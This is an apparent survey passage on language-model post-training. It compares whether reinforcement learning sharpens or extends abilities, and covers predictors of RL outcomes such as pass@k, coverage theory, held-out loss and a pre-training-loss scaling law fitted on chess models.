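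To investigate the early runs that failed, Bansal and colleagues compared two runs that started from the same 4-billion-token checkpoint and differed only in their random seed. Training reward rose almost identically in both, but only one improved substantially on GSM8K. The other barely improved when given one attempt per problem and got worse when given 32. Its reward on validation problems had settled at 10% of the maximum, which is what a model earns for putting an answer in the right format without solving the problem. With so few correct answers to learn from, chance may decide whether the model learns the mathematics or only the format.

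Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of RL depended on whether SFT came first. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied SFT first, it raised pass@32 a lot, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine them. They conclude that sharpening is largely a side effect of the SFT that usually comes before RL.

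That conclusion goes too far, because the maths models of Yue and colleagues had no SFT before RL and still narrowed. Those models had finished pre-training and, unlike the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints, could already solve many of the test problems with enough attempts. It seems more likely that RL sharpens whenever the model can already produce most of the solutions that RL would find, and that SFT and long pre-training are two ways to reach that point. Bansal and colleagues also measured only up to k = 32 attempts, while the base models of Yue and colleagues often needed more than that to catch up with the RL-trained models.

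Training on varied worked solutions widened the model's range more than RL did. Bansal and colleagues normally used one of the roughly 23 solutions per problem in the SFT data. When they used all of them, SFT alone beat every version with RL at pass@8 and pass@32. Like Yue and colleagues' distillation result, this suggests that a model learns new ways of solving a problem more easily from someone else's solutions than from its own attempts.

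However, SFT lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues therefore averaged an RL update and an SFT update at each step. This kept the model's general abilities and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but it lowered pass@1.

### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem already. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually solve almost any problem. By that standard, RL could add almost nothing. Both sides instead use a practical limit of roughly a thousand attempts or fewer. The conclusion can depend on that limit. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If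 RL raises its success rate to 30%, the model has gained an ability that users could not in practice have got from the base model, even though the base model could occasionally produce the solution.

With a practical limit in place, the result depends on which problems the researchers test. Yue and colleagues mostly used benchmarks that base models can largely solve with enough attempts, and found that RL only sharpened what the models could already do. Yuan and colleagues found the same on their easy problems, but on their hard ones they found that RL extended the model's abilities. The chess results also vary with difficulty, and Qu's vary with how often the model succeeded before RL.

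The result also depends on the problems used in RL. The model must sometimes solve them, and they must require the skill that the harder problems need. Models trained with RL on single skills did not learn to combine them, and models learned nothing from RL on problems they never solved.

Whether RL extends what the largest models can do is less clear. The clearest cases of extension come from artificial tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The broadest evidence that RL only sharpens comes from real benchmarks and models of up to 32 billion parameters, but its RL runs were short by current standards. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

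## Can the final result be predicted from the pre-trained model?

Developers have to choose checkpoints and decide how to use their compute before they know how each choice will turn out. Trying every option takes a lot of compute. *OpenDataArena* (2025) ranks about 120 SFT datasets on base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which took more than 600 training runs and 10,000 evaluation runs. RL takes even more compute. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues used over a million GPU-hours for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which included RL runs of up to five days each on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

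A measurement on the pre-trained model that takes little compute could replace most of these runs if it predicted their results. But a measurement that predicts which of two models will end up better may not predict how high either will score or which problems it will learn to solve.

### Telling good answers from bad

A base model's score on a standard test may not predict its performance after further training well. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* found only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades free-form medical answers against lists of criteria. Multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows, while HealthBench also measures whether its answers cover the right points and avoid harmful claims.

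Base models follow instructions too unreliably to be tested directly on HealthBench, so the researchers tested whether a base model can tell a good answer from a slightly worse one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an answer, GPT-4.1 checked it against every criterion, and Gemini revised it until it met them all. Gemini then wrote a second answer of similar length that failed one to five criteria and met the rest. For a question about resuscitation, the worse answer might recommend the wrong drug but otherwise be just as good. The base model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. The researchers expect this score to predict post-training results because a base model that already ranks the answers correctly has less to learn from preference training.

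One study built 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions and creative writing, and used them to test 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The base models' scores had a correlation above 0.9 with their instruction-tuned versions' results on the corresponding tests.

The results depend heavily on how the pairs are made. When the researchers paired the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers from GPT-5, GPT-5 itself picked the better one only 27% of the time. When they had a model rewrite one passage of a good answer, base models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored about 80%, probably because the edit left detectable traces. Neither set of pairs could separate strong base models from weak ones.

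The 0.9 comes from models of very different sizes, each post-trained by its own developer, so it doesn't show that the score can be used to choose between two similar checkpoints. In a small RL experiment that came closer to testing this, the researchers trained three Qwen models on HealthBench for 200 steps. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters finished ahead of the older Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, as their scores on the medical pairs (53.9% and 40.7%) had predicted, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came first. However, three models would fall into the predicted order by luck one time in six. A score of 40.7% is also worse than guessing between two answers, so some of that model's errors may come from the question format or a systematic bias. The researchers call recognising good answers necessary but not sufficient, since a model may recognise a good answer that it can't write.

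### High SFT scores and worse RL results

A developer who can afford SFT but not RL would naturally choose the model with the highest score after SFT. Kang and colleagues tested this choice on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They varied the SFT data and the number of epochs, trained every version with the same RL, and averaged the scores on seven maths tests.

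Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs on the same data, but training for more than two did not improve its score after RL. SFT raised Qwen3's score far above its base model's, yet RL gave a better final result when it started from the base model. Training on only the shortest worked solutions raised SFT scores quickly but led to lower scores after RL than training on a random selection. Short solutions resemble what the model would already write, so they are easy to learn but teach it less. In one set of Llama runs, the SFT score accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final score.

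Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on SFT examples held out of training, which falls at first and then rises as the model starts to memorise. The other is pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose two models both answer correctly in 10% of attempts. If the first always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@64 is 10%. If the second solves every problem one time in ten, its pass@64 is 99.9%. RL can reward the second model's correct answers on every problem, while the first model has almost nothing left to learn from RL.

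The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score. A correlation of 1 means the predictor puts all the models in the right order.

| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama, varying amount of SFT | Mistral, varying amount of SFT | Llama, varying SFT data | Mistral, varying SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
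| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable across datasets, because some are harder to predict than others. Pass@64 allows that comparison but requires many sampled answers to every problem (256 in these experiments).

These correlations probably somewhat overstate how well pass@64 predicts the final score. Kang and colleagues measured both on the same seven tests, so they didn't check whether pass@64 predicts other abilities. They also took the best result from at least four RL runs per model, which hides how much the runs varied, and excluded Qwen3 because its versions all ended up at nearly the same score.

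SFT scores predict the final result better when the gap between candidates is large. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) compares RL from a base model with RL from checkpoints saved after each epoch of SFT. On problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, RL raised the base model from 21.7% to 24.9% and the third-epoch checkpoint from 46.7% to 48.5%. RL added slightly more to the base model, but the third-epoch checkpoint started 25 points ahead and gave the best final result. Smaller leads can also last through at least the beginning of RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training was about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified after SFT and stayed ahead through 20 RL steps, too short a run to show what happens later.

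Too much SFT may harm later RL by making a model's answers too similar. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that links poor RL results to a loss of variety in overtrained checkpoints. The same work proposes checking how varied a model's answers are before starting RL.

### Coverage and why next-token training raises it

Pass@64 is an estimate of a model's coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of how pre-training produces it. They compare the model with the source of its training data:

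$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the source gives to the prompt $x$, and $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ are its probabilities in the source and in the model. $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of these answers that are at least $N$ times less probable in the model than in the source, so a lower value is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the source and 0.1% in the model, the ratio is 100, so the answer counts toward the share at $N=50$ but not at $N=1{,}000$. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this share determines how well a model does when it gets about $N$ attempts and a checker keeps the best one, provided the source contains good answers.

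The pre-training loss depends on the same ratios, but it averages their logarithms, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose model A gives every answer a tenth of the right probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its average log-ratio is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Model B gives 99% of answers exactly the right probability. The other 1% are 1,000 tokens long, and B gives each of their tokens three-quarters of the right probability, which makes the whole answer about $e^{288}$ times less likely than it should be. B's average is about 2.9, so its loss is worse than A's. But B will produce almost any answer as often as the source does, while A needs ten times as many attempts for every answer.

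Next-token training nevertheless tends to improve coverage. It favours the model that gives the training answers the highest total log-probability. Each time a model gives an answer at most $1/N$ of the probability the source gives it, its total falls by at least $\log N$ relative to a model that matches the source. If this happened on 5% of 1,000 answers at $N=100$, those answers would lower the total by at least $50 \times 4.6 = 230$. To still have the highest total, the model would have to give other training answers more probability than the source does. Probabilities add up to one, so with enough data no model can do this by much unless it is flexible enough to memorise the answers. The model with the highest total must therefore have few such failures, and the larger $N$ is, the fewer it can have. Answer length hardly matters, because the argument uses only the minimum loss of $\log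 N$ per failure.

Chen, Huang and colleagues checked this on small models trained to reason about graphs. The gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage did not depend on length. The loss kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did.

Nobody can calculate $\text{Cov}_N$ for a real model, because the true probabilities in web text are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints. They compare each checkpoint with every other, counting how often the other gives a held-out answer at least $N$ times as much probability, and select the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method chose a better checkpoint for pass@N than choosing the lowest loss did, and it needs no RL.

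The theory simplifies considerably. It assumes that the training text consists of prompts and answers, that the prompts are alike in both stages, and that the model can match the source. It also counts each text separately, although many texts can reach the same correct answer. Its proofs cover choosing the best of several attempts, so they don't establish the minimum coverage that RL needs.

Other work connects coverage with RL more directly. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the resources RL needs stay manageable as long as the base model's chance of a correct answer is not vanishingly small. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model that started with 3.5% correct answers learned under RL after a delay, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started with 0.3% largely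 failed to learn. Bansal and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RL for all their pre-training checkpoints, including those with more maths text or more parameters. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so the team suggests measuring it as a quick check before committing to a run.

### A law linking pre-training loss to RL results

Pass@k needs thousands of sampled answers, whereas the pre-training loss costs nothing extra. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study that traced RL through chess puzzles, tests how far the loss alone can go. The researchers pre-trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, for different lengths of time, gave them all the same SFT, and ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They fitted the pass@1 score on puzzles of medium difficulty with

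$$R(C_{RL}, N, T) = f\big(L_{pt}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref}\big)$$

$R$ is the score after RL, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens. $C_{RL}$ is the compute spent on RL, in arithmetic operations, and $C_{ref}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ operations. $L_{pt}$ is the pre-training loss on games the model has not seen. The function $f$ maps that loss to the expected score at the reference amount of RL compute. The function $g$ is the slope, the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

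In an invented example, two checkpoints of the same model differ in how long they were pre-trained. The one trained for less time has a loss for which $f$ gives 40%, and a slope of 6 points. The one trained for longer has a lower loss, for which $f$ gives 50%, and a slope of 8 points.

| RL compute (operations) | $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter pre-training | 28% | 34% | 40% |
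| Longer pre-training | 34% | 42% | 50% |

Here, a model with longer pre-training starts RL with a higher score and gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A developer can also use the law to decide how to divide compute between the two stages. Suppose one checkpoint took $10^{18}$ operations to pre-train and the other took $5\times10^{18}$, and the developer has $6\times10^{18}$ in total. The law predicts a score of 32% with the shorter pre-training, which leaves $5\times10^{18}$ operations for RL, and 34% with the longer one, which leaves only $10^{18}$.

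In the real data, a lower loss almost always went with a higher score after RL. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. Some of the 0.99 probably reflects the fitted lines rather than measured scores, since runs that stopped before $10^{20}$ operations have to be extrapolated to that point. Loss was a weaker predictor of the score after SFT alone. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, and for the same number of tokens, larger models improved slightly faster. When the researchers left out one RL run at a time and predicted it from the others, the law's predictions matched the run well.

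The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share in the best combinations rose from 5% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest. With a small budget, pre-training is the better use of compute because RL can't make up for a weak start. Once the model is good enough, more pre-training helps less, and RL becomes the better use.

To extend the results to models they had not trained, the researchers combined the law with a standard formula for the loss and tried 400 ways of dividing each of 260 compute budgets between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to the number given by the Chinchilla rule, so planning for RL did not change how long to pre-train a model of a given size. These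 are shares of arithmetic operations. An operation can take longer in one stage than in the other, so RL's share of a developer's bill may be quite different. The result also applies only to pass@1. A developer whose users can check many answers should use less of the budget for RL, because RL did little for pass@16.

The same researchers tested the idea on language, using a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly web pages about maths. They took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens upwards and finished each with 5 billion tokens at a falling learning rate, which removes most of the unfairness of comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run. After SFT and RL on maths problems, the checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher, and the slope again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token count. But with one model size and one main run, loss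 and token count change together, so this test can't show that each has the separate effect the law describes.

The law describes only the early part of RL. A score that gains the same number of points with every tenfold increase would eventually pass 100%, and earlier work on long RL runs found an S-shaped curve that flattens. On easy puzzles, where the stronger models already scored near the maximum, their slopes were too small and the relationship no longer held. The law is therefore consistent with Abnar and colleagues' formula, in which scores on a later task approach a ceiling.

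### Which problems will improve

Average scores don't show how a model does on individual problems, but developers often make decisions about them. Many drop problems from RL if the model fails every attempt, or start with those it nearly solves. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested whether it is possible to predict which problems a model will improve on.

Duan used 18 post-training runs, most of them released by other groups. Eight started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ten from a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size. Duan tested the models on up to 1,532 competition problems, sampling most problems 256 times from the base model and 64 times from each trained model. Duan then measured each problem's gain in success rate, looking mainly at the 156 and 249 problems that the two base models solved at least once but in less than about 10%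 of attempts.

A prediction could be poor because the predictor is weak or because the outcome is mostly chance. To tell which, Duan split the runs for each base model into two halves, averaged the gains in each half, and calculated the correlation $r$ between the two sets of averages. A standard formula then gives the reliability of the average over all runs, $R = 2r/(1+r)$, and no predictor can be expected to have a correlation above $\sqrt{R}$ with that average. For example, if $r$ is 0.67, $R$ is 0.80 and $\sqrt{R}$ is 0.90.

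The measured ceilings were 0.89 and 0.90, so on average, independent runs largely improve on the same problems. Single runs match much less closely. Two checkpoints from different groups had a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for the other. Each run's gain is calculated by subtracting the same measurement of the base model, which makes the runs look more alike than they are. With separate measurements, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

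Duan then compared what a developer could know before training with these ceilings:

| Predictor of each problem's gain | Distilled model | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability the base model gives to a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Success rate of a related 7-billion-parameter model | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Combining all the signals did no better than the best one alone. The best signals explained 30% of the predictable variation for the distilled model and 24% for Qwen2.5-Math. Labels for the problems' topic and type explained about 2% for the distilled model, the only one on which Duan tested them. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, their gains correlated at only 0.25, so improvement on a problem depends mostly on the particular base model rather than on how easy the problem is to learn.

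Gains were easier to predict from a model that another group had already trained from the same base model. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from one such checkpoint. The average correlation was 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the prior signals combined. This method is useful for a popular open model, but not for a new base model that no other group has trained yet.

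These results are compatible with the success of pass@k as a predictor because they concern a different quantity. Kang and colleagues predicted a model's final score averaged over hundreds of problems, so errors on individual problems largely cancel out. A model's final success rate on a problem also reflects much of what the base model could already do. When Duan predicted final success rates instead of gains, the same signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation, about twice as much as they did for gains.

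### When a lower loss comes with a worse result

The chess law predicts that a better pre-trained model will also be better after later training, but several earlier experiments found exceptions. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers varied.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on a further 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mixture of sources and the way they filtered the text. Some versions learned to fill gaps in a passage instead of predicting the next token. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the models on commonsense questions, questions with retrieved documents and questions to be answered from memory, and compared all 1,225 pairs of models. The model with the lower pre-training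 perplexity did better in only 33%, 38% and 35% of pairs respectively, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Perplexity did worse than chance at identifying the better model because it favours versions trained on next-token prediction, and many versions trained with other objectives were better after SFT. Perplexity calculated on a gap-filling task identified the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs, and few-shot scores on the questions with retrieved documents did so in 70% to 77%. A classifier that combined five such measures reached about 75%. It did well when the two models' final results were far apart and poorly when they were close.

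In the chess experiments, by contrast, every model had the same objective, data source and training recipe, so loss fell because a model was larger or had seen more tokens. Loss therefore ranks models well when they differ in compute, but badly when they differ in how they were trained. The weight-decay experiments of Han and colleagues and the comparison of learning-rate schedules fit this, since in both, changing a setting lowered the loss without helping the fine-tuned model.

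Catastrophic overtraining is harder to explain this way, because Springer and colleagues did vary the number of tokens. But the drop in OLMo-1B was small, and a rank correlation of 0.99 across chess models that ranged from very weak to fairly strong still allows models of similar strength to swap places. The drop also came after far more tokens per parameter than in the maths check, which went no higher than 200. OLMo-1B's fine-tuning differed from its pre-training far more than chess puzzles differ from chess games, and Springer and colleagues tested old abilities that SFT could damage, whereas the chess researchers tested only the skill that they had trained.

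A law that covered both cases would need a term for how easily later training damages the model, such as the model's sharpness, and nobody has fitted one. For now, a developer can use the pre-training loss to decide how large a model to train and for how long. Pass@k or a short trial of the later training is a safer guide for choosing between data mixtures, objectives or learning-rate schedules.
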